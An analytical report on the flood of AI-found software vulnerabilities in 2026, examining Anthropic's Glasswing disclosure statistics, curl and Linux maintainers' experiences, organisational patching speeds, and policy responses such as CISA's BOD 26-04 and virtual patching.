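A row can include items that are not in the row above. Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of the reports without the firms checking them, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything, and warns that these may include false alarms. Anthropic also counts a patch whether or not the maintainer replied to the report.

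The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the candidates they reviewed. That rate is weak evidence of how many of the other 31,590 would be confirmed, because the programme gives priority to findings that look serious.

Review is the slowest step before a report goes out. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) listed just over 29,000 candidate flaws, about 6,000 of them reviewed. By 2 November the models had found nearly 9,000 more candidates, but the firms had reviewed only a few hundred more. Anthropic writes that it has not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity, so part of the backlog builds up before any maintainer hears of it.

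### Why the record has two counts of fixes

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity used the ledger's 217 and called the result "a staggering failure". The fix rate depends heavily on which count of fixes is used and what it is divided by:

| Count of fixes | Share of 37,966 candidates | Share of 5,087 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 217 (ledger) | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 (dashboard) | 1.7% | 12.4% |

Maintainers cannot patch a flaw that nobody has told them about, so candidate flaws are a poor basis for judging them. Candidates are more useful for judging the whole programme, because attackers with a similar model could find the same flaws.

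On 22 May, the Anthropic dashboard had counted 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6.1 percent. The dashboard's fix rate has since doubled to 12.4 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The ledger's lower rate of 4.3 percent does not show that maintainers have fallen further behind in relative terms, because it comes from a different source than the May figure.

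The improvement looks slightly larger than it was because Anthropic changed its counting method. According to its notes, the November totals leave out duplicates, which earlier updates included. If a quarter of May's reports were duplicates, roughly the same share as in November, excluding them would put May's rate at about 8 percent.

The ledger's count seems to lag behind the actual fixes. Anthropic hides the name of the affected project until a finding's disclosure window closes, and in September Garrity could see the projects for all 202 findings then marked as fixed. This suggests that a patched flaw is marked as fixed only when its details become public. That delay cannot explain the whole gap. In June VulnCheck described the policy as a 45-day wait after a patch, and the dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September. Most of those should have become public by late October,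 but the ledger still had only 217 findings marked as fixed at the start of November. Extensions may account for some of the rest. Anthropic also updates the ledger in occasional large batches, and Garrity suspects that nobody checks it carefully.

Makers usually publish a CVE together with the patch, so the 442 CVEs that he traced to Anthropic are another reason to doubt the figure of 217. His widely repeated finding that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September also comes from the ledger, while the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period.

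The 629 figure is probably more accurate, but it may still be too low because Anthropic counts only patches it knows about and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them. Many reports were also recent. The ledger had about 2,300 reported findings in early September and more than twice as many two months later. Unless Anthropic was entering old reports late, over half of the findings reported by then were still within the usual 90 days.

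Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. An average like this covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the remaining reports will take.

### How well VulnCheck's criticism holds up

Garrity argues that Project Glasswing "overwhelms" maintainers with "underwhelming" findings. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic for a response but had received none when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* was published. However, the company's definitions and figures counter some of the criticism.

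Garrity noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 in September to about 1,650 in November. He took this as proof of an earlier warning that, while Anthropic sat on its findings, other people would find and fix the same flaws. But Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own. A finding that matches a flaw already known to others goes under "withdrawn", together with retracted findings and entries that Anthropic replaced after an edit. There were 419 of these. (Garrity gives the number of duplicates as both 1,654 and 1,670. Only 1,654 makes the categories add up to the ledger's 7,349 entries.)

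Poireault writes that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. By November, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the count of direct reports was 3,225. According to Anthropic's notes, many of the duplicates were findings it had already reported. Maintainers therefore probably received more than a thousand reports of bugs that Anthropic had already told them about, and someone had to identify each repeat.

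Garrity also questioned how the rate of confirmed findings could rise to 94.2 percent while duplicates and withdrawals multiplied. Both were possible because the rate covers only findings the outside firms reviewed, and a real bug counts as confirmed even if it is a duplicate. Poireault mistakenly described as validated all 5,276 ledger entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn, though Anthropic had sent most of its reports without the firms' review.

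Reports can be "underwhelming" partly because the flaws are less severe than Claude rated them. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude for 88 percent of the 1,868 findings that both had rated, but they agreed on only 170 of the 302 that Claude had called critical. Maintainers were more sceptical, and rated only about half of a smaller group as high or critical. Anthropic attributes the difference to projects' own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. That is reasonable, but maintainers still have to work out which of the reports marked "high" deserve the label.

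Many of the findings were serious. Of the 300 flaws that Garrity had credited to Anthropic or Glasswing by late September, 39 were critical and 141 were high-severity, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). One critical flaw was in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt connections and check whom they are talking to. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge the certificates used in those checks. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The project has patched the flaw, and the dashboard lists 12 other public CVEs for wolfSSL.

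The criticism about workload is stronger than the criticism about the quality of the findings. More than 1,400 reports had received no reply by November, and the backlog grows when reports arrive faster than maintainers can patch the flaws, even if every report is correct.

### Flaws that partners find in their own software

Most of the flaws Project Glasswing has found are not in the open-source record. In October Anthropic announced that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News. Scans of open-source projects had added another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical.

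The partners' figure is larger than the total number of entries added to the CVE list by early December. Most of these flaws therefore cannot have had their own CVE number, probably because they were in private software, shared a number or were still waiting for a patch.

A company that finds a flaw in its own product can have the programmers who wrote the code fix it. It needs no disclosure window, and no outsider has to convince a volunteer that the flaw is real. Partners may therefore fix flaws much faster than open-source projects do, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But Anthropic's total is for verified flaws, and the company has not said how many the partners have patched, so the fix rate for Glasswing as a whole remains unknown.

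Anthropic based the total on a survey that only some partners answered, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, or about 650,000 flaws. That estimate is a guess about organisations that did not supply figures, and those that did may have had the most flaws to report. Even the surveyed total is more than three times the number of open-source candidates, so Garrity's percentages describe only the part of the programme in which maintainers outside the partner companies have to fix the flaws.

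### What OSS Scanner leaves to maintainers

Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by making human review optional. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans an open-source project and emails the model's findings directly to the maintainers. A report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and sometimes includes a proposed patch. The maintainers must then run the reproduction, decide whether the bug endangers anyone, and rate it, as the outside firms would have done.

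*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program that projects must apply to join. Projects can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave. Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline, which makes a large batch easier to handle, but a deadline may begin later if Anthropic confirms the flaw through its ordinary process.

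Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service to projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports. The service mainly accepts established software that many others depend on. It is not intended for the volunteer in the earlier example, who has a day job and forty unread reports.

Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 findings, from 48 projects, that an early version had rated high or critical. They found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. This is an impressive result for findings that no person had filtered, but it covers only the top two ratings, and a full scan also produces many minor findings.

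Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help maintainers. These groups can use the credits to have Claude check reports and draft patches, but the credits do not pay maintainers to review the results and take responsibility for them.

### curl's 45 reports

The best-documented case of a project receiving such reports is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes publicly about almost every stage of handling them. For years, people had sent curl reports of flaws that an AI model had invented. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports, partly to discourage these false ones.

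In May, curl received its first scan by Mythos Preview. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the scan covered 178,000 lines of some of the most heavily tested code. The model listed five "confirmed" flaws. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug, according to Security Affairs' *The world's most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing.

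On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a much more serious flaw, which could let a malicious server take over a machine uploading a file to it. If the server broke off the upload in a particular way, curl freed a piece of memory but kept its address, and could then write the server's data there and run it as a command. The attack needed so many conditions that a crash was more likely than a takeover. Even so, the curl team rated the flaw high severity, only the third to get that rating since 2021, and brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

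curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November it received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The figure that VulnCheck and Poireault reported, 19 rejections out of 34, was an interim count: the team had then confirmed six flaws as low severity and had nine reports left to assess. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final verdicts on all 45. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were "just bugs". Three were not bugs at all. The last was backwards: its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about.

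By curl's standard, 11 percent of the reports were correct, but 41 of the 45, or 91 percent, described a real problem in the code. That is close to the rate at which the outside firms confirm Anthropic's findings. Much of the argument over whether AI reports are any good arises because some people count every real bug and others count only security flaws. The model is nearly always right by the first measure, but the curl team sees it as unable to tell a security flaw from a harmless mistake.

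The 45 were also unusually minor. Anthropic's analysis had rated 44 of them low severity and one medium, so they do not contradict the test of 97 serious findings. curl had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. In this batch, 80 percent were "just bugs", compared with about 43 percent of all the reports curl received earlier in the year.

Stenberg says that worthless AI reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The new problem, in his words, is "high volume, high quality". All of the hundreds of reports that curl received over a few months involved AI. Most are hundreds of lines long, even for a trivial bug, and many describe combinations of settings that no real user would choose. The team can't ignore the least important ones, because under the CVE Program's appeals process someone else could assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability that curl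 had dismissed.

The curl project has tried two ways of coping. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, despite a warning that the CVE rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. When the pause ended, Stenberg knew of no harm from it, and the maintainers had caught up on other work. Since 26 October, curl has handled all flaws below high severity in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers can now read about those flaws before a patched release exists. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but sees no alternative, because the main maintainers are close to their limit.

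He welcomed OSS Scanner's help but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed when he published the results.

### OpenSSL and Linux

OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, has had a better experience. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He rated Anthropic's reports, including the model's unedited output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He most valued having a working exploit attached to the report, because an engineer can run it and know immediately that the flaw is real. Stenberg also praises AI reports for this. An exploit shows that a bug exists, but curl's team spent November deciding which bugs mattered.

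For Linux, the burden includes proposed patches as well as reports. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, publishes a test version of the kernel almost every week before each final release. In August he called unusually large test versions a "new normal" and attributed them to people reviewing the code with AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*.

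By November Torvalds was more hopeful. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) repeats The Register's summary that the worst "may be behind us". His remark was tentative and referred to recent test versions, and the version he was announcing was large, partly because he had held some code back from the week before. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that he saw the many AI-assisted fixes as encouraging progress in reducing the kernel's bugs.

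In BPF, the part of the Linux kernel that lets small programs run inside it, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. A maintainer who receives a fix along with the problem can skip the diagnosis and just check the change, but this saves time only if the fix is good. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who stepped down because poor AI-written patches wasted too much time. Stenberg's remark that the worthless material has gone therefore applies to vulnerability reports to curl and can't be extended to Linux patches.

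The people who assign and track Linux's CVEs may not feel the relief either. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* described them as "completely overwhelmed" as the number of entries per kernel release approached 2,000. The team also gives CVEs to ordinary bug fixes, which inflates that number, but each entry still takes work.

A peak in Linux flaw reports would make sense if current models had already found most of the flaws they can find there. A stronger model could then start another wave, even after a few smaller test versions of Linux. In October, Stenberg wrote that he did not expect reports about curl to slow down for at least several months.

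## How fast companies and agencies patch, and what they have changed

After a maintainer releases a patch, the companies and agencies that run the software still have to install it. They were already getting slower at this before AI-found flaws became common. Verizon, a US telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches, found that the median time to patch rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025. The share of flaws that organisations fixed completely fell from 38 to 26 percent.

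According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the study drew on 13,000 organisations and covered November 2024 to October 2025, so its data end five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. IT Brew's *By the numbers* ties the 43-day figure to flaws on CISA's known-exploited list, a much smaller group than the "critical" bugs to which Axios applied it. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Organisations have the most reason to patch them quickly, so they may well take longer over ordinary ones.

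### Nine days or 43

Qualys, a security firm that sells patching software, gave Verizon more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record follows one known-exploited flaw on one machine, from the day a scanner detected it until someone fixed it. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports a median time from detection to fix of nine days in both 2024 and 2025.

The two medians probably measure different things. Verizon's seems to count the time until an organisation has fixed a flaw everywhere, while Qualys counts each machine separately and leaves out those not yet patched. If a company has 100 machines with the same flaw, patches 80 in nine days and reaches the last one on day 43, both figures describe it correctly. The longer figure is often more useful, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

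Qualys' averages are longer than its medians because a few forgotten servers can stay unpatched for a year or more. Across all the flaws, the average time from detection to fix fell from 32 days in 2024 to about 24 in 2025. But for Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a popular toolkit for Java programs, the average was 266 days, 5.4 times the median.

Qualys also publishes the share of cases still open at fixed intervals after CISA listed the flaw. This is a better measure, since it includes the machines that nobody has patched:

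| Days after listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Organisations got better at patching until 2024, then fell back to roughly their 2023 level. The number of cases grew from 69 million in 2022 to 527 million in 2025. Abbasi (2026) concludes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that staff worked as fast as ever but had more work than they could handle.

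That explanation is incomplete, because a larger load raises the share of cases still open only if it makes staff slower on at least some machines. If staff fix 73 of every 100 cases within four weeks and keep that pace when the load doubles, they will fix 146 of 200, and the share still open will stay at 27 percent. The steady nine-day median does not show any such slowdown because it excludes cases that were still open.

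Patching may have slowed less than the change suggests. By my calculation from Qualys' totals, 80 percent of the 2024 cases were still unpatched on the day CISA listed the flaw, compared with 86 percent in 2025. That accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the two years at day 7. Organisations fixed about 64 million cases before the listing in 2025, up from about 49 million in 2024, but the total number of cases grew faster. Qualys attributes the fall in the share fixed before listing to the volume of cases, though the share would also have fallen if CISA had listed flaws sooner.

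Seven days after a scanner detected a flaw, between 58 and 64 percent of cases were still open in each of the four years, although the load grew almost eightfold. Verizon suggested that this might be a "speed of light" for patching by people. If a shortage of staff set the pace in the first week, the share still open should have risen sharply as the load grew. Fixed schedules fit the pattern better. For example, a bank that can take its loan system down only every second Sunday has to wait for that Sunday, however many engineers it has.

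The eightfold growth also overstates how much human work grew, because a single automated job can install the same patch on thousands of machines, and Qualys would count each machine as a closed case. Some of the growth came from Qualys covering more organisations, although the company describes that part as modest.

The measured backlog grew before the 2026 surge. At the end of the 2025 data, 47 million cases were open, up from about 11 million a year earlier. This supports the claim that many organisations were already falling behind on their most dangerous flaws, but it can't show how much AI added to the backlog.

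### What people say when a survey asks them

Organisations report much faster patching in surveys. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026), 9 percent of organisations reported fixing serious flaws in live applications within 24 hours, and another 74 percent within a week. The Alliance, a non-profit, conducted the survey in January 2026, before the surge. It questioned 902 IT and security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Known vulnerabilities behind most application security incidents*.

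Taken at face value, that means 83 percent of organisations fix serious flaws within seven days, while Qualys' records show only 32 percent of known-exploited cases fixed a week after listing. The populations and the flaws differ, but hardly by enough to explain that gap. A security manager asked for a typical time will probably think of the patches that went normally, or of the company's target, and forget the unpatched server at a branch office that the scanner still finds every week.

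Other surveys have the same weakness. Adaptiva's *State of Patch Management Report 2026* (2026), from a firm that sells patching software, found that most of its 200-odd respondents deploy patches within six days and called this a major improvement, whereas Verizon's records show organisations getting slower. *Mean Time to Breach* (Vakulov, 2026) cites a report by Automox, which also sells patching tools, in which half of organisations took five days or more. The two results are similar, but Adaptiva's sounds better because it describes the faster organisations, while Automox's describes the slower ones.

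Miggo, which sells software that shields unpatched programs, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance survey. Of the organisations that took four to seven days to patch, 97 percent reported an incident involving a known flaw, against 77 percent of those that patched within 24 hours. This difference is weak evidence that speed prevents break-ins, because only about 80 respondents were in the fastest group, and organisations that patch within a day probably differ in many other ways, including how much they spend on security. The 77 percent rate in the fastest group also suggests either that speed protects rather little or that respondents counted minor events as incidents.

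A third figure, from Qualys' *Enterprise Remediation Benchmark* (2026), is an average of five months and ten days to patch "complex" applications, based on 2025 data. It covers only the applications with the longest delays, such as Java, .NET and Citrix Workspace, where staff have to check that other programs still work. The figure is often applied to the whole industry, but it doesn't show how long companies take to install a browser update. It is more relevant to Java4Shell. A company that started patching when Oracle released its fix on 17 November and took the average time would finish in late April 2027, though an emergency should go faster.

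Six days into the PHP emergency, which came during the surge, owners had patched about a quarter of the PHP services that Censys could see. That is no faster than organisations patched known-exploited flaws in general in 2025, even though agencies on several continents had told everyone to patch at once. The comparison is loose because Censys counts hobby sites and abandoned servers along with banks, but it gives no sign that the alarm in 2026 made slower owners much quicker.

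### Hiring a thousand contractors

Companies have put more people on patching. The clearest example is Bank of America, which added 1,000 contractors to 3,000 of its own staff. That would be a one-third increase in capacity if the existing staff all worked on patching full time, but CNBC's figures, as Forlini relays them, don't establish that. At an assumed $100 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, the contractors alone would cost $200 million a year.

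A bank wouldn't spend that much on a problem it expected to pass in two weeks, so the hiring is good evidence that the bank had more work than its staff could do. It isn't evidence that the extra people cleared the backlog. They also bring a risk, because a contractor in their second week at the invented bank won't know about the branch scanners' faulty files, which someone who has worked there for ten years may remember.

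Most organisations can't respond like this. A town council or a small clinic may have one technician, or none, and depend on an outside supplier serving fifty other customers that week. A large hospital may have the money but still have to wait for the makers of its scanners and infusion pumps to certify a patch. For small organisations, the useful measures need fewer people, such as automatic updates or moving a service to a provider that handles patching.

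The US government faced the surge after cutting staff. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* describes severe cuts to civilian agencies' budgets and staff under President Trump. Hendrix and Faler noted in November that CISA had also lost Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led its vulnerability-response branch. One departure doesn't show how much the agency can handle, but hers came at an awkward time, just after CISA took on a larger role in deciding what every civilian agency should patch.

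Before leaving, Cerkovnik objected to names like "vulnpocalypse", arguing that people find it harder to act on a serious threat if its name makes it sound unsolvable. "Overwhelmed" has a similar defect, because a manager who hears it learns that there is too much work but not which part could wait.

### CISA's answer is to let most flaws wait

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that orders civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. According to Automox, the shortest deadline under the earlier rules was 15 days, for critical flaws on machines open to the internet. Those rules had no category for flaws that could safely wait.

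CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline by four questions:

- Can strangers reach the machine over the internet or another public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's known-exploited list?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists a deadline for each of the sixteen possible sets of answers, and the deadlines follow a fairly simple pattern. "Yes" to the last question means total control.

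| Number of "yes" answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is on the list; 60 if the machine is public or the attack automatable; next major upgrade if the only "yes" is total control |
| None | Next major upgrade |

If a flaw in the top row is on the list and gives an attacker total control, staff must also check whether anyone broke in before they patched it.

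Assuming CISA judged that October's PHP flaws gave attackers total control, an agency with the flaws on a public web server would have had two possible deadlines before CISA listed them: 14 days if the attack was hard to automate and three if it was easy. After CISA listed them on 26 October, the deadline would have been three days in either case, and CISA did give agencies three days. Inside Privacy explains that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. Doing so after the listing would have extended the deadline from three days to 14, but only if the attack was hard to automate.

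The argument for the directive is that it removes more work than it adds. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said that only 1 percent of flaws needed fixing within three days and that more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. AFCEA reports these as figures for federal agencies generally, but CyberScoop reports that they came from one large agency. Another agency with more public websites could have a much larger share of urgent flaws. Even at 1 percent, an agency with a million open cases would have to fix 10,000 of them within three days.

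Butera said CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it wanted a limit agencies could meet. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that they assume a patch exists. Qualys' records support the lawyers' doubts, since organisations in 2025 left about two-thirds of known-exploited cases open after a week. But those organisations lacked the permission agencies now have to put other work aside, which CISA is counting on to make the deadline achievable.

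The lawyers also worried that private companies would treat the deadlines as a standard for everyone. A hospital that copied the three-day rule but kept patching everything else at the usual pace would have to rush some fixes without reducing its other patching work.

I think the directive has a further weakness: it grades each flaw separately, but an attacker can combine several, as Mythos Preview did with the Linux kernel. Under the directive's table, a flaw that gives partial control of an internal machine can wait for the next upgrade, even if it is the middle step of such an attack.

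The system's other weakness is that it needs prompt answers. CISA has promised to publish answers to three of the four questions for every CVE. NIST gave up analysing every entry in its own database in April, when CVEs were arriving at about a third of November's daily rate. Three short answers take less work than a full NIST analysis, but an agency can't know its deadline until someone has supplied them. Axios reported that former CISA director Jen Easterly has also warned that waiting for confirmed attacks before acting is becoming riskier. The directive partly allows for this, because a flaw can get a three-day deadline without being on the list.

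None of this can explain the NSA's outage. The directive exempts national security systems, and civilian agencies don't have to start following the new timelines until 7 December, three weeks after the outages, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. CISA was setting short deadlines for particular flaws before then, as with PHP, so some civilian agencies were already working in a hurry. It is too early to tell whether the directive will get agencies to fix urgent flaws sooner than they did in 2025, or whether intruders will get in through the flaws they put off.

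### A clearinghouse for reports

An executive order in June established a clearinghouse for AI vulnerabilities. In July the Trump administration said the clearinghouse had begun accepting reports, according to Axios.

A clearinghouse could help most with duplicates. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz each reported the same PHP fault to the same small team within two weeks. If all three had gone through one office that compared reports, PHP's developers might have received a single report with three sets of evidence. The office could also warn the makers of other affected products at the same time, which would have mattered for Java because it has many separate versions.

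The office would do little for the bank or the town council, which need people and time to install patches. It would also hold a collection of unpatched flaws that any intelligence service would want to steal. If it has too few experts to check what comes in, reports will be delayed there before they join the maintainer's queue. The number of reports it has merged and the time it keeps each one are better measures of its work than the number it has received.

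### Britain's advice to update by default

In his "patch wave" post of 1 May, Ollie Whitehouse of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted a "forced correction", as quoted by Computer Weekly. He meant that software makers had put off fixing weaknesses in their products for years, and that AI would now expose many of them at once. The CVE figures since then have confirmed his prediction.

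The NCSC's priorities resemble CISA's. It advises organisations to start with internet-facing equipment and then work inwards, Infosecurity Magazine reported. CISA lets agencies leave many of the remaining flaws until the next upgrade. The NCSC instead recommends "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

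CISA's approach saves staff time by reducing the number of patches they have to deal with soon, while Britain's reduces the attention each patch gets, because staff no longer decide whether to install it. Britain's policy of updating by default suits an office laptop, where a bad patch disrupts one person's morning, but CISA's approach suits a payments system, where a bad patch can halt a bank's operations.

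Companies already divide their software roughly along these lines. Qualys deployed 150 million patches for its customers in a year, about 40 million of them with no person involved. Customers mostly use automatic patching for common, low-risk programs such as the Chrome browser, the file compressor 7-Zip and the meeting software Zoom. Automatic patching therefore works on a large scale for programs like these, but Qualys doesn't report how often it broke something. It would be rash to assume the same method is safe for a bank's central database.

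The NCSC also suggests automatic "hot patching", which changes a program while it is running. Staff don't have to restart the machine, so they avoid the kind of trouble Clayton described at the NSA. But an unsaved setting goes unnoticed until the next restart, perhaps months later, when fewer people will remember what changed.

The agency doesn't expect patching to be enough. It wants makers to adopt memory-safe designs, which stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it, and CHERI, a processor design that enforces similar limits in hardware. Either should block the fault in the invented document library even if the programmer forgot the length checks. Adopting these designs would reduce the number of patches needed, but replacing old code takes years and will cause regressions too.

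### Shielding a program until someone can patch it

If an organisation can't patch in time, it can try to keep the attack from reaching the flaw. Security firms call this virtual patching. In the document-library example, the bank would leave the library unchanged and put a filter in front of its loan system to reject files with a false length.

Staff can switch on such a filter in minutes, without a restart, and switch it off just as fast. That makes it attractive to a bank whose outage window is two weeks away. The filter would also reject files from the bank's old scanners, as the patched library did, but the bank would find this out while it could still easily undo the change.

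A filter also covers only the routes its author thought of. If staff can load files from a shared drive as well as through the website, an attacker who gets onto the internal network can bypass the filter. An attacker may also find another way to trigger the same fault, one the filter doesn't recognise. This is a practical worry, because OpenAI sent PHP's developers further ways to exploit the same flaws five weeks after its first report.

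The US government accepts shielding in some cases. Under FedRAMP's rules, a cloud provider need not fully fix a flaw by the deadline in CISA's directive if it reduces the danger enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. Because of the directive, FedRAMP moved the date these rules become compulsory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Providers that miss that date have until 7 March 2027 to comply under a corrective plan before they lose their certification. Under the rules, providers should also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence otherwise, which is sensible now that AI models write exploits.

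There is less evidence that shielding works than the enthusiasm for it suggests. Miggo advertises that it reduces more than 90 percent of exploitable risk in under an hour, but this is a sales claim from a press release, not a trial result. Miggo's survey finding that 73 percent of respondents would adopt virtual patching is also weaker than it sounds, because the question described a product that blocks attacks reliably and with few false alarms, which almost anyone would want.

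During October's PHP emergency, Cloudflare switched on its filters more than ten hours before the official patch, and the feared wave of break-ins didn't follow. The filters may have helped, but it is hard to tell how much, because the exploit was also difficult to copy and many operators had taken their sites offline. Cloudflare could learn more by counting the attacks its filters stopped and running those same attacks against unpatched test servers to see how many would have succeeded.

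## Whether attackers are using more flaws

CISA's directive lets agencies postpone most patches because attackers use only a small share of known flaws. If the number of known flaws doubles and that share stays the same, the number of urgent patches doubles too. But if attackers keep using about the same number of flaws, the urgent work hardly grows, and an organisation that rushes every patch risks breaking its own systems for little extra safety.

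### Where the 1.4 percent figure comes from

Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws for which evidence of an attack first appeared in the first half of 2026. Dividing them by the CVEs published in those six months, about 35,000, gives 1.4 percent. But many of the 495 were old, and 55 had been public for more than four years. The ratio therefore shows a trend, but not the chance that any one flaw will be attacked. If the number of CVEs published suddenly doubled, the ratio would fall even if each flaw were just as likely to be attacked, because evidence of an attack can take time to appear.

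The ratio was already falling before the 2026 surge, from a peak of 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023 to 1.9 percent by the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

A constant rate of 1.4 percent would mean about 670 attacked flaws for the 48,150 CVEs of 2025 and about 1,400 for the 100,222 that VulnCheck had counted by 13 November 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports a higher number for 2025, 884, or 1.8 percent. Only 47.7 percent of those flaws had a 2025 CVE number (VulnCheck, 2026), so counting only them roughly halves the rate, to 0.9 percent.

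VulnCheck would have had to add about 900 flaws after June to reach 1,400 by 13 November. That is roughly 200 a month, compared with 83 a month in the first half of the year.

### How much the lists have grown

CISA's list suggests that attacks increased after June, but by less than the number of reported flaws. In *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, a review of the third quarter for Cisco Talos, Rosendahl (2026) reported that CVEs had risen 105 percent on a year earlier, while CISA's additions to its list had risen 37 percent. He argued that finding a flaw doesn't mean attackers will use it. Dividing 1.37 by 2.05 gives 0.67, so by this measure the share of flaws that attackers use fell by about a third.

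The number of attacked flaws still grew, and the growth was speeding up. Three months earlier, Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) had put the increases at 49 percent for CVEs and 13 percent for CISA's list. If CISA added flaws at an even pace through 2025, the two reviews imply that its additions in the third quarter of 2026 were about 85 percent higher than a year before. CVEs more than tripled in the same quarter. If additions to VulnCheck's list sped up after June as much as CISA's did, the list would have reached about 1,100 flaws by mid-November, or 1.1 percent of the year's CVEs.

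This counts against FIRST's June forecast. Help Net Security reported then that the urgent part of the patching load would stay flat and that teams patching live systems could expect steady work through the end of 2026. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, and 37 percent growth would raise that only to about 22.

CISA adds few flaws to its list each month. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 82 additions in the first half of 2026, or 14 a month. That count may include only flaws published in 2026. If so, CISA added about 150 in all, or 25 a month, because Talos found that 46 percent of the entries were older. Organisations were publishing about 5,800 CVEs a month at the time.

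| List | Attacked flaws | Growth in attacked flaws | Growth in CVEs, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 in 2025; 495 in January–June 2026 | 12% | 46% |
| Google | 127 in 2025; 141 in January–August 2026 | 67% | 79% |
| CISA | Growth rate only, January–September | 37% | 105% |

The first two rows compare monthly averages with those for all of 2025, using Epoch AI's CVE counts. The CISA row compares the same months of each year.

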